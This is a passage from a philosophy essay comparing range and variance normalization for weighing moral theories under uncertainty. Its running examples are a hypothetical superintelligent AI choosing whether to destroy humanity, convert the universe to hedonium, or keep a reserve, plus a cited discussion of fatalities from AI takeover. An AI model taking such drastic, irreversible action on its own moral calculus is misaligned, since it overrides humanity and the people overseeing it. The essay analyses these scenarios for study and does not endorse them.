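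A commenter on the essay proposes assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same on every theory, so that remote possibilities cannot affect the scale. The commenter concedes that this could go badly wrong for theories on which money hardly matters, and suggests using a small share of everything the agent owns. The reply is that the value of a dollar reflects only what a theory implies about small changes from the agent's current position, so two almost identical theories could get very different weights.

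### When the extreme option is the best one

E has been a terrible option so far, but hedonium is extreme because it is so good on the impartial theory. Suppose that in the first example E is worth 1,000 on that theory instead of −1,000, and still 0 on the protective theory. The impartial theory's range is now 1,000, from A at 0 to E at 1,000.

| | A (spare humanity) | B (harm it) | E (extreme option) |
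|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial theory (0.6), rescaled | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Protective theory (0.4), rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected | 0.40 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

Including E makes A better than B, just as it did when E was terrible. But this doesn't help humanity, because E is better than both. The AI would refuse to harm humanity for a gain of 10 but would do so for a gain of 1,000.

If E were worth 10²² instead of 1,000, it would still win by 0.60 to 0.40, because the range grows exactly as fast as the gain. Range normalization stops a theory with a small credence from dominating a decision merely because some option is astronomically good on it. If the protective theory had the 0.6 credence instead, A would beat E by the same margin, however many galaxies E involved. In a choice between the two theories' best options, where each is the worst option on the other theory, the option that is best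 on the theory with the higher credence wins.

Much then depends on whether the normalization still includes E. Suppose the AI's spacecraft fails, making E impossible. A narrow normalization would again use only A and B, and the AI would harm humanity for the gain of 10 that it had just regarded as trivial. On a fixed scale that still took full account of E, A would stay ahead of B, 0.40 to 0.006.

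### Sophie and the murderer at the door

The best-known objection to range normalization concerns theories with very different shapes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 percent in bounded utilitarianism. On the utilitarian theory, no outcome can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying.

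Under range normalization, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Suppose that Sophie's family has four members and that a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. The utilitarian range is then 20 billion lives, and saving the family is one five-billionth of it. The difference between lying and telling the truth is the absolutist theory's entire range, because that theory treats every option as either forbidden or fine. After multiplying by the credences, the absolutist reason to tell the truth is still about 50 million times as strong as the utilitarian reason to lie. Sophie should therefore lie only if doing so would save at least about 200 million people.

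Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that, under this method, she should tell the truth even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001 percent, which they call incredible. This is not what we'd want from a method meant to give theories influence in proportion to their credence.

The absolutist theory wins because it is "bipolar", meaning that it sorts options into two classes. Any decision between the classes puts the theory's whole range at stake, and such decisions are common. The bounded utilitarian theory is an "outlier" theory, on which most options are close together in value and a few are extremely good or bad. Those few set the range, so the differences among the other options count for almost nothing.

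The example works only if the scale runs from the best to the worst option Sophie could ever have. If she normalized narrowly and could only lie or tell the truth, utilitarianism would win by 0.99 to 0.01. The broad form that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer uses the expected range, and it can also favor saving her family. Suppose that one decision in a billion has all 20 billion lives at stake, the rest have four, and a lie is always among the options. The expected utilitarian range is then about 24 lives. Saving her family is worth a sixth of that, so utilitarianism wins by about 0.17 to 0.01.

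This defence works for Sophie because she will almost certainly never decide the fate of billions. But it would fail for a powerful AI. If one in a thousand of the AI's decisions had all 20 billion lives at stake, the expected range would be about 20 million lives, and the four family members would again get almost no weight.

In the AI's case, this bias could benefit humanity. A protective theory may be bipolar, if it distinguishes acts only by whether they gravely wrong humanity. The impartial theory is an outlier theory if most of what the AI does involves a tiny share of the resources it could reach. If both conditions hold, range normalization would forbid the AI to wrong humanity for a small gain, even if the AI had low credence in the protective theory. But a protective theory could instead allow for degrees of wrong. If some available atrocity is a thousand times worse on that theory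 than killing everyone painlessly, then the painless killing takes up little of the theory's range, as B did in the second example.

### The case for range

Despite these problems, range normalization does surprisingly well on formal tests. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares it with methods that equalize the variance, the average difference between options, the gap between the mean and the maximum, or the gap between the mean and the minimum. The essay calls range normalization the "dumbest" way to normalize, but finds that it has every desirable property that only some of the methods have.

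Range normalization is appealing partly because it is simple. Calculating a theory's range over a given set of options takes only the highest and lowest values the theory assigns, with no measure over the options. Range normalization also passes the cloning test, and it treats a theory and its upside-down version alike. Another test in the essay concerns information that makes no moral difference.

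Suppose an AI is about to learn whether a planet has life on it, and thinks both answers equally likely. In either case, it can then choose between two acts. On theory 1, these acts differ in value by 10 if there is life and not at all if there isn't. On theory 2, it is the other way round. The AI's options are policies that specify an act for each case, so it has four. On each theory, two policies have an expected value of 0 and two have an expected value of 5.

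Now suppose that if the planet is lifeless, the AI will also learn whether its star is slightly redder or bluer than expected, each equally likely. The colour is irrelevant on both theories. But there are now eight policies, because the AI could act differently under a redder star than under a bluer one.

| | Without the star's colour | With the star's colour |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1, range | 5 | 5 |
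| Theory 2, range | 5 | 5 |
| Theory 1, standard deviation | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Theory 2, standard deviation | 2.50 | 1.77 |

Theory 2's range doesn't change, but its standard deviation falls because half the policies now produce the better result under only one colour of star, which gives them a middling value of 2.5. If the policies count equally, variance normalization would give theory 2 about 41 percent more weight relative to theory 1, for a reason that is morally irrelevant on both theories. The essay presents this as a big worry about variance, since an agent could never safely ignore details such as the colour of a star or of the ink on a proposal.

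Treating options as policies also makes the range somewhat less sensitive to extreme outcomes that are very unlikely. The range runs from the lowest to the highest expected value of any available policy, not from the worst to the best conceivable outcome. If no policy gives the AI more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing an atrocity, that atrocity adds at most a millionth of its badness to the range.

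In another comment on the essay, a reader points out that going through all the policies is often impossible in practice and suggests drawing a sample, which would favour some form of variance. But sampling is a poor way to find a range. When the AI lists its options by which of the 20 billion galaxies it converts, nearly every option converts about half of them, and a random sample of a million options would typically span only about 700,000 galaxies. A capable AI could instead look for the two ends directly, by working out the worst thing it could do according to each theory as well as the best, which it would presumably work out anyway.

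The idea that theories should have equal say can also support range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose measuring a theory's influence by how far its values are from those of a theory on which all options are equally good. If distance is measured by the gap between the best and worst options, theories have equal influence when their ranges are equal. Other measures of distance lead to other methods, including variance normalization.

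## Scaling theories by their variance

Equal say requires theories held with equal credence to have equal influence. A case that violates it shows its appeal. Suppose someone is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001 percent credence in a theory on which no lie is justified unless it saves at least 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories put the same value on a life, that 0.0001 percent credence counts against lying as heavily as 10⁹⁴ lives would, so the person should refuse to lie even to save billions. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls this perverse and uses equal say to judge between normalization methods. Its authors disagree about whether the principle bears on how theories really compare, but they agree that it matters for someone who wants a fair weighting or needs a scale where none exists.

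"Influence" could mean several things, though. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord make it precise in two ways and argue that the most natural version of each leads to variance normalization.

### Distance from indifference

One measure of a theory's influence is how far its values lie from those of the nearest indifferent theory, on which all options are equally good.

With two options, A and B, each theory is a point on a graph, with the value of A on the horizontal axis and the value of B on the vertical axis. The theories that are indifferent between A and B form a diagonal line. A theory that values A at 4 and B at 1 lies at (4, 1). The nearest indifferent theory is at (2.5, 2.5), where both values equal the first theory's mean, and the distance between the points is about 2.12. A theory that values A at 3 and B at 4 is only about 0.71 from the diagonal. Giving the two theories equal say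 means scaling the first theory's values down or the second's up until the distances match.

With n options and a mean value of m, the distance is

√((v₁ − m)² + (v₂ − m)² + … + (vₙ − m)²) = √n × standard deviation

The article leaves out the √n and equates the distance with the standard deviation. The slip is harmless because n is the same for every theory, so equal distances still mean equal variances.

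This argument uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance. If distance is instead the sum of the differences on each option, the nearest indifferent theory assigns every option the median value. Giving theories equal say then means equalizing their average distance from the median. If distance is the largest difference on any single option, equal say leads back to range normalization.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance isn't obviously the right choice, but they defend it on the grounds that it treats all directions in the space alike, which makes the geometry unusually well behaved. This seems a weak reason to give some moral theories more weight than others. The axes of the space are the agent's options, and it isn't clear why anything should stay the same when one rotates them into mixtures of options. The argument also assumes that each decision has finitely many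 options and that all of them count equally.

### Equal voting power

The other argument comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that their vote decides the election, assuming all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply this idea to credence. They start from complete ignorance about how an agent divides its credence among theories, then ask what difference it makes to add a tiny amount of credence to one theory.

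Adding a tiny credence p in a theory usually doesn't change how an agent ranks two options, A and B. It can reverse the ranking only if the rest of the agent's credence leaves A and B almost tied, with a gap smaller than about p times the gap between them on that theory. The chance of a reversal is therefore proportional to the theory's gap. If A is better than B by 3 units on one theory and by 1 unit on another, extra credence in the first theory is three times as likely to change the ranking.

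If power is simply the chance of changing the decision, equal power means equalizing the average difference between pairs of options. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that the size of the improvement should count too. Getting its way about a pinprick matters much less to utilitarianism than getting its way about a million deaths. In the example, a reversal is three times as likely on the first theory and also worth three times as much, so that theory has nine times the power:

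expected gain from a little more credence ∝ (v(A) − v(B))²

Adding this up over all pairs of options, weighted by how likely each pair is to occur, gives the theory's variance up to a constant factor.

The gain has to be measured in some unit, but the theories lack one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the gain to be measured on the same scale that the agent uses to decide. They prove that only variance normalization meets this requirement while giving every theory equal power.

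The proof assumes that, in the initial state of ignorance, the probabilities are smooth, near ties between options are possible, the effect of a little extra credence has a finite average across decisions, and options turn up independently of one another. The most questionable assumption for an agent with vast options is that all options are interchangeable at the start, so swapping their labels leaves the probabilities unchanged.

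Under this assumption, a near tie between filling the universe with hedonium and doing someone a small kindness is, implausibly, as likely as a near tie between two small kindnesses. When theories disagree wildly about hedonium, its combined value across them will rarely be very close to that of the kindness, so a little more credence in one theory would rarely decide between the two. The squared difference therefore overstates a theory's power over its extreme options. If the chance of a near tie were inversely proportional to the difference, power would grow in proportion to the difference rather than to its square.

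Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance because it is the only method that both arguments can support. Their choice to count the size of the gain is more persuasive than their choice of Euclidean distance, since a theory that prevailed only on trivial matters would have little influence.

### The four shapes of theory

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also test the methods on four kinds of theory. Two of them came up in Sophie's case: Bipolar theories, with two classes of option, and Outlier theories, with a few extremes. On a Top-Heavy theory, most options are near the best and a few are far worse. A consequentialist theory with a low ceiling on value and a very deep floor would be an example. On a Bottom-Heavy theory, most options are near the worst and a few are far better.

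The table gives an invented example of each, with 100 options that count equally. The last two columns show the gap between the best and worst options after each kind of normalization.

| Shape | Original values | After range normalization | After variance normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | 50 options at 0, 50 at 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outlier | 1 at 0, 98 at 0.5, 1 at 1 | 1 | 14.1 |
| Top-Heavy | 1 at 0, 99 at 1 | 1 | 10.1 |
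| Bottom-Heavy | 99 at 0, 1 at 1 | 1 | 10.1 |

Both methods treat the Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy theories alike. But variance normalization gives the Outlier theory about seven times the range of the Bipolar theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues welcome this because it offsets the advantage that range normalization gives Bipolar theories. Equalizing the average difference between options, or the average distance from the median, also gives the Bipolar theory a smaller range. They admit that intuitions about the four shapes don't settle which of these methods is best.

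Sophie has 1 percent credence in the absolutist theory, which forbids lying. Suppose that lies make up half of her options by weight. Lying and telling the truth are then 2 standard deviations apart on that theory. Suppose also that the two extremes of her utilitarian theory, ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, each have a weight of one in a trillion, and that the stakes in all her other options are small. The standard deviation of the utilitarian theory is then about 14,000 lives. Under variance normalization, Sophie should therefore lie if this would save at least about 290 people, compared with about 200 million when range normalization runs from the best to the worst option she could ever have.

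That is an enormous improvement, but variance normalization still forbids the lie that would save her family of four. It would allow the lie only if the two extremes each had a weight below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

### What one extreme option does

Sophie's result depends on how two tiny weights combine with two enormous values. The general rule is easiest to see with a single extreme option. Suppose that a theory values this option at M and all the others at about zero, and that the extreme option has weight e. The mean is eM, and the variance is e(1 − e)M². When e is small, this gives

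standard deviation ≈ M × √e

An ordinary difference of d therefore shrinks to d ÷ (M√e), and the extreme option ends up M ÷ (M√e) = 1 ÷ √e above the others. Because M cancels out, making the extreme option a thousand times better doesn't raise it any further above the others once it dominates the variance, though making it rarer does.

The other methods based on distance follow a similar pattern:

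| What the method equalizes | Its size with one extreme option | How far the extreme option stands above the rest | If e = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range over all the options | M | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | M√e | 1/√e | 1 million |
| Average distance from the median | Me | 1/e | 1 trillion |

The cap of 1 holds only for the range over one fixed list of options. The broad form averages ranges across decisions, so a rare decision can have a range far above the average.

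Ordinary options also differ from one another. If their values have a standard deviation of s around zero, the variance of the whole list is about s² + eM². The extreme option contributes more than all the others combined when

M > s ÷ √e

When e is 10⁻¹², M has to exceed a million times the ordinary spread. The next table uses this weight and sets s to 1.

| Value of the extreme option | Standard deviation | What an ordinary difference of 1 counts for | How far the extreme option stands above the rest |
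|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1.41 | 0.71 | 707,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 million |
| 10²² | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 million |

Below the threshold, the extreme option hardly affects the scale and keeps its full value. Far above the threshold, increasing M further only makes the ordinary differences count for less.

Variance normalization can therefore let a theory with little credence dominate a decision. Suppose an agent has a credence of one in a thousand in the theory in the last row, and the rest in a Bipolar theory that forbids the extreme option. The reason to take the extreme option is worth 1 million × 0.001 = 1,000 units. If the Bipolar theory puts half the options by weight in each class, the reason against is worth only about 2. Equal say permits this because the theory with the extreme option has little influence on everything else. This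 may be fair across all the decisions an agent might face, since almost none of them include the extreme option, but it is much less reassuring when the agent does have that option.

In a narrow normalization, the effect depends on how many options are available. If n options count equally, a lone extreme option is about √n higher than the others when n is large, and about 2.1 higher when n is 3.

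With variance normalization, as with range normalization, an extreme option that the agent would never choose can reverse decisions. In the previous section's first example, adding an atrocity worth −1,000 stopped the AI from harming humanity for a gain of 10. With expected ranges, the atrocity had to be available in more than about one decision in 200 to change the choice. With variance, a weight of about one in 32,000 is enough, if the other two options share the remaining weight equally. The threshold is lower because a remote possibility contributes to the expected range in proportion to its probability, but to the standard deviation in proportion to the square root of its weight, which is much larger than the weight itself when the weight is tiny.

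### Variance voting in trained agents

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, published in 2021, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman observed a reversal of this kind in software. MacAskill had called the method "variance voting" in his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014). Ecoffet and Lehman adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

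Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on small grids in which a runaway trolley heads for a group of people. The agent can divert it towards one bystander by standing on a switch. The utilitarian theory subtracts a point for every person harmed. The deontological theory, on which some acts are wrong in themselves, subtracts points only for harm the agent causes. The number of people in the trolley's path varied from 1 to 10. They trained each variant once, for 10 million steps, and then mapped the agent's choices across 300 levels of credence and 300 values of group size.

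For each theory, the agent learned to estimate the total future value of moving in each of four directions. It divided the differences between these estimates by the theory's standard deviation, weighted them by credence, and took the action with the highest total. The variance was an average over the situations the agent met, so the normalization is broad, but it is based on the agent's own behaviour instead of a fundamental prior.

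The estimates also had to reflect what the agent would do next. In one grid, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley only after lying to a guard. When the utilitarian estimates assumed the push would follow, the agent often lied and then didn't push, which is bad on the deontological theory and achieves nothing on the utilitarian one. Basing the estimates on the compromise the agent would actually follow largely removed this mistake.

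Variance voting did much of what Ecoffet and Lehman hoped. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten changed the choices of an agent that simply added up the raw scores, but made no difference to the variance-voting agent. That agent was also more willing to use the switch when more people were in danger. In a version with three options, it sometimes chose a compromise that neither theory ranked first:

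| | Push the large man | Divert the trolley into 2 people | Do nothing, so that it hits X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The agent diverted the trolley when its credences in the two theories were fairly close, and more readily as X grew.

Ecoffet and Lehman compared this with Nash voting, in which a separate program for each theory has a fixed budget of votes and learns to use it strategically. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won in the simple trolley problem, however many people were in danger, and the agent almost never compromised in the three-option version.

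Suppose each program must vote in proportion to its theory's true values, and each vote uses up the square of its size from the program's budget. If the agent meets a fixed sequence of situations, the largest votes the budget allows are the theory's values minus their mean in each situation, divided by the standard deviation. Giving every program the same budget therefore produces variance normalization. This result depends on the squaring, as Euclidean distance does. If each vote used up only its own size, equal budgets would equalize average distances from the median instead.

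Ecoffet and Lehman then added an extreme option, a "doomsday" action worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never took this action, but in many cases where it had previously used the switch, it now did nothing and let the trolley hit the larger group. Doomsday had increased the utilitarian variance more than the deontological variance, so the utilitarian preference for using the switch counted for less after normalization.

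For example, in a single decision with ten people in danger and only two options, the agent should use the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 percent. Adding doomsday as a third option, with all three counting equally, raises the threshold to about 77 percent.

An obvious fix is to leave out any option that is worse than another on every theory. This excludes doomsday, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that even a small credence in a third theory that favours doomsday would put it back among the options. For almost any atrocity, an agent uncertain about many theories may have some credence in one that favours it.

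Basing the scale on the agent's own behaviour creates another problem. Ecoffet and Lehman describe two theories with equal credence that disagree about a first choice by the same amount. Whichever theory the agent follows, it then faces a second choice with higher stakes under that theory than under the other. This raises the followed theory's variance (to 1,300, compared with 1,252 for the other) and so weakens its vote on the first choice. The agent switches to the option the other theory favours, and the same thing happens to that theory. Their algorithm never converges, though they suggest that an agent able to choose at random could settle on giving each option equal probability.

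These experiments provide modest evidence about how a capable AI would behave. The grids were tiny, Ecoffet and Lehman set the theories' values by hand, and one training run can't show how much results vary between runs. The doomsday result matters mainly because it follows from the formula, so better training wouldn't remove it.

Later work has taken other directions. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) replaces credences with a ranking of theories that allows ties, so it doesn't need to specify how large a gain on a lower-ranked theory would outweigh a loss on a higher-ranked one. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) considers the more basic question of whether reward signals can represent moral reasons at all. It finds this easier to make sense of when an agent has several reward functions, because each can represent a different kind of reason.

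### When the variance is infinite

Doomsday was worth only −300, but some theories have no worst or best option, and so no finite range to divide by. Variance normalization may still work if the more extreme options have small enough weights. An option's contribution to the variance is roughly its weight times its squared value, so an option a hundred times as good contributes less only if its weight is more than ten thousand times smaller.

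Suppose a theory gives its options values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without end. If each option has a fifth the weight of the one before, the range is infinite but the standard deviation is only about 1.5. If each has a third the weight of the one before, the mean is finite, at 2, but the variance is infinite because the squared values grow faster than the weights fall.

Dividing by an infinite standard deviation is undefined, but cutting off the list of options shows what happens as the list grows. The standard deviation is about 2,200 if the list stops after 50 doublings and about 2.9 million if it stops after 100. After normalization, an ordinary difference of 1 therefore shrinks toward zero as the list gets longer. The gap between the last option and the ordinary ones still grows, from about 5 × 10¹¹ standard deviations after 50 doublings to about 4 × 10²³ after 100.

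In the limit, the theory loses all influence over finite stakes, however confident the agent is in it. An agent with 99 percent credence in the theory would decide every ordinary question by its other theories alone, provided that they had finite variances. If an AI's fundamental prior includes universes with unlimited resources and so gives the impartial theory an infinite variance, the value of converting all 20 billion galaxies within reach, which is still finite, would get no weight against a protective theory with a finite variance.

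This is hardly a principled way to protect humanity. If the protective theory also had infinite variance, the balance between the two theories would depend on where one cut off each list. One might also doubt that the agent should ignore a theory it is almost certain of merely because, on that theory, there is no limit to how good things could be.

### Normalization as a cure for fanaticism

Many philosophers hope normalization will prevent fanaticism, which is the opposite problem from losing all influence. Calvin Baker calls a decision theory fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs dominate an agent's choices. The standard example is a mugger who promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. Even a tiny chance that the mugger is telling the truth could give handing over the wallet the highest expected value. Similarly, a moral theory that assigns enormous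 stakes to ordinary decisions can dominate the choices of an agent who maximizes expected choiceworthiness, even if the agent thinks the theory is very unlikely to be true.

*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives a version of the problem that is especially hard to dismiss. Any theory has an "amplified" version that ranks every option the same way, for the same reasons, but with stakes a million times as high. This agreement makes it hard to justify being certain that the amplified version is false. Normalization removes the difficulty because the two versions have identical values after rescaling.

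Baker argues against normalization because it also erases differences in stakes that an agent should care about. Suppose someone divides their credence equally between the view in Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, which demands great sacrifices to help people in need, and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, which advises everyone to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should devote far more of their resources to helping others than to relaxing. But normalization gives the two views equal weight. Baker concludes that it is hard to see how maximizing expected choiceworthiness could respond to the stakes without becoming fanatical.

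Someone who normalizes only when theories have no common scale might reply that Baker's intuition presupposes one. On this view, if Singer's theory has more at stake than Dudeism, the agent should use that comparison instead of normalizing. This reply seems right, but it makes normalization much less useful against fanaticism. A theory is fanatical only if its stakes are enormous compared with those of its rivals. Fanaticism can therefore arise only when the stakes can be meaningfully compared, and normalizing then means ignoring that comparison.

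Baker's claim that normalized theories are entirely insensitive to stakes is too strong. On a broad scale, Singer's view would have more influence over a large donation than over an evening of bowling. But even a broad scale cannot represent the idea that little is at stake in any decision according to Dudeism.

Baker also overstates how well normalization avoids fanaticism and the problems of infinite value. In the earlier example, variance normalization let a theory with a credence of one in a thousand outweigh its rival by about 500 to 1, because that theory's best option was extreme and rare. A theory that gives infinite value to an option with positive weight has no finite variance, so the method cannot normalize it.

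## Working out whether humanity is spared

In the earlier examples, the AI had to choose between sparing humanity and harming it. The AI in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can also divide the universe between humanity and hedonium. Whether humanity survives then depends mostly on how much value the division loses on each theory's scale.

### Hedonium and the Milky Way

If the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure, Bostrom's AI would convert the universe into hedonium, and humanity would probably die. In *Science AMA series*, a public question-and-answer session, Bostrom says that an AI with pleasure as its goal might turn matter into hardware optimal for computation and use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria.

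If the Milky Way were set aside for them, humans and animals could instead build civilizations that last for billions of years. Bostrom grants that someone who accepts the pleasure theory but prefers this outcome does not always put morality first, though they may still give it great weight.

This is a trade between morality and what people want. An AI that is unsure which moral theory is true has a different reason to keep a reserve, because destroying humanity might be gravely wrong. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, defend a general version of the plan, which is to preserve Earth and its surroundings and optimize the rest of the accessible universe for something of moral value. They recommend it partly as a hedge, since it does well whether life on Earth should continue or something better should replace it. They call the case for it strong but not definitive. They also find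 the arguments against favouring one's own species compelling, and these count against a reserve.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper about digital beings that could get far more welfare from resources than humans can, quantifies a similar compromise. It compares giving humans everything, giving the digital beings everything, and giving the digital beings 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as the best option. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90 percent as good as humans having everything, because the total wealth would be so enormous. Bostrom (2024) illustrates the same attitude in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, where he says that people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 percent chance of a hundred.

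None of these works applies range or variance normalization to the choice, so the calculations from here on are illustrations, not published results. The split is an easy case. If each perspective's values run from 0 to 1 and the AI has equal credence in both, giving everything to either side scores 0.5 and the split scores about 0.95. The AI would give everything to the digital beings only if its credence in the human perspective were below about one in 9,000, and everything to humans only if that credence were above about 91 percent.

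### A test for the reserve

Suppose an AI divides its credence between the protective theory and the impartial theory, on which value is proportional to the number of galaxies converted to hedonium. It can leave everything as it is (Leave), convert everything except the Milky Way (Reserve), or convert everything (Convert).

Humanity survives under both Leave and Reserve, so suppose that the two are equally good on the protective theory. Reserve then beats Leave as long as the AI has any credence in the impartial theory, and humanity's fate depends on whether Reserve also beats Convert. It does when

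credence in the protective theory × humanity's share > credence in the impartial theory × the reserve's share

Humanity's share is the difference between Reserve and Convert on the protective theory, divided by that theory's range or standard deviation. The reserve's share is the difference between Convert and Reserve on the impartial theory, divided by the impartial theory's range or standard deviation.

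Under range normalization, the reserve's share is one galaxy in 20 billion, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If, on the protective theory, only humanity matters and nothing is worse than destroying it, humanity's share is 1.

| | Leave | Reserve | Convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies converted | 0 | 20 billion − 1 | 20 billion |
| Impartial theory, rescaled | 0 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 |
| Protective theory, rescaled | 1 | 1 | 0 |
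| Expected, with equal credences | 0.5 | almost 1 | 0.5 |

Reserve wins easily, and would still win if the AI's credence in the protective theory were one in ten billion. If the reserve were a single star system out of 10²², a credence of about 10⁻²² would be enough.

The AI needs so little credence because Reserve gives up so little of what the impartial theory values. Without Reserve, it would have to choose between Leave and Convert, and would destroy humanity whenever it found the impartial theory more probable.

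A threshold this low also gives influence to theories that would harm humanity. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is an essay on how many people would die if AIs with unintended goals seized power. It argues that even a very slight motive to keep humans alive could save them. A commenter replies that slight motives to do other things with Earth would then matter too, such as restoring its ecosystems in a way that kills everyone. Similarly, suppose the AI has a credence of one in a million in the protective theory, and two in a million in a theory on which Earth should be a wilderness without people. It would turn Earth into a wilderness and remove the people, who would survive only if the AI could satisfy both theories, for example by moving them to another planet.

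### When every rights-holder counts

A moral theory that protects only humans is odd. A more plausible protective theory would forbid killing any rights-holder, meaning any being with the same claim not to be killed that humans have. Some digital minds could presumably qualify.

This makes the theory more inclusive but weakens its protection of humanity. An AI that can convert the universe could also create 10⁵⁰ digital people and painlessly kill them. *Superintelligence 8* estimates that the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ emulated lives, a hundred million times as many. If each killing is equally bad, the protective theory's range now runs from no killings to 10⁵⁰, and killing eight billion humans accounts for only 8 × 10⁻⁴¹ of that range.

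With equal credences, Convert beats Reserve, because the Milky Way's share of the impartial theory's range is about 6 × 10²⁹ times as large as humanity's share of the protective theory's range. Convert still wins if the reserve is only one star system, because that system's share of the impartial theory's range is 10⁻²², about 10¹⁸ times too large for Reserve to win.

With equal credences, the reserve survives only if its share of the universe's resources is smaller than humanity's share of the rights-holders the AI could kill. Each human can therefore have no more matter than the universe could supply to each of those rights-holders. If the 10²² stars each weigh as much as the sun, the limit is about 200 kilograms per person, which is not much more than the person's own body. If the AI could create and kill all 10⁵⁸ rights-holders, the limit is about 2 milligrams. Humans lose this comparison,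 as they lost to hedonium, because they use a lot of matter.

Protecting other inhabited places as well doesn't change the result. Baum and Owe suggest that the AI could leave a reserve around any extraterrestrial life it finds. If a thousand galaxies each contained eight billion rights-holders, sparing them all would prevent a thousand times as many killings as sparing humanity alone, but it would also leave a thousand times as many galaxies unconverted.

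The result depends on assuming that the wrong grows in proportion to the number killed. If it grew with the square root of that number, humanity's share would be about 9 × 10⁻²¹, enough to save a star system but not a galaxy. If it grew with the logarithm, the share would be about a fifth, enough to save either. Humanity would also keep a large share on a theory that treats the loss of an entire natural civilization as a special kind of wrong, beyond the number of deaths. But it is hard to defend a theory on which ten billion killings are only slightly worse than one billion, or one on which killing digital people hardly matters.

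### The same choice under variance

Variance normalization also requires a measure over options. Suppose that the options of converting all or nearly all of the universe have a combined weight of 10⁻¹², and that the stakes in the AI's other options are small. The standard deviation on the impartial theory is then about a millionth of 20 billion galaxies, or 20,000 galaxies. Suppose also that on the protective theory only humanity matters, and half the AI's options by weight are forbidden and equally wrong.

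| | Leave | Reserve | Convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial theory, in standard deviations | 0 | 1 million − 0.00005 | 1 million |
| Protective theory, in standard deviations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected, with equal credences | 1 | about 500,001 | 500,000 |

Reserve is again the best option. Keeping the Milky Way loses 0.00005 units on the impartial theory, while destroying humanity loses 2 on the protective theory. But the choice between Leave and Convert is now reversed, by a million to 2. The next table gives the credence in the protective theory required for humanity to be spared under each method.

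| | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| For Reserve to beat Convert | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| For Leave to beat Convert | 0.5 | 0.999998 |

An AI that uses variance normalization and can keep a reserve will therefore spare humanity even if it thinks the protective theory is very unlikely to be true. If it cannot keep a reserve, it will destroy humanity even if it is 99.9 percent sure that doing so is gravely wrong.

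The figure of 2 comes from a theory that forbids half of all options. If the theory forbids only the destruction of humanity, and the options that destroy humanity are as rare as conversion, the gap between permitted and forbidden options is also about a million standard deviations. If the AI then has equal credence in the two theories, Leave and Convert are roughly tied, as they were under range normalization. A theory that treats lying as no better than destroying humanity therefore protects humanity far less than one that permits lying.

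The loss from reserving the Milky Way also grows as the conversion options get less weight. If their weight were 10⁻²² instead of 10⁻¹², the reserve would lose 5 units, more than the 2 on the other side. Paradoxically, an AI whose measure gave almost no weight to converting the universe would then refuse to leave even one galaxy unconverted.

### How rare atrocities can help

Under range normalization, an option that kills 10⁵⁰ rights-holders makes humanity's share negligible just by being available. Under variance normalization, the share also depends on the option's weight. If that weight is a and the option dominates the variance, humanity's share is 1/√a times what it is under range normalization.

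The table shows humanity's share for atrocities of different sizes, each with a weight of 10⁻³⁰. Conversion still has a weight of 10⁻¹², so leaving a galaxy unconverted loses 5 × 10⁻⁵ units under variance normalization, and leaving a star system unconverted loses 10⁻¹⁶. The last two columns show the largest reserve that survives if the AI has equal credence in the two theories.

| Rights-holders killed | Humanity's share, range | Humanity's share, variance | Reserve, range | Reserve, variance |
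|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 80,000 | Galaxy | Galaxy |
| 10³⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | Star system | Star system |
| 10⁴⁰ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | None | Star system |
| 10⁵⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ | None | None |

In the third row, the atrocity is rare enough that variance normalization saves a star system that range normalization would convert. In the last row, the atrocity's weight would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹ for a star system to be saved, and below about 3 × 10⁻⁷² for the galaxy to be saved.

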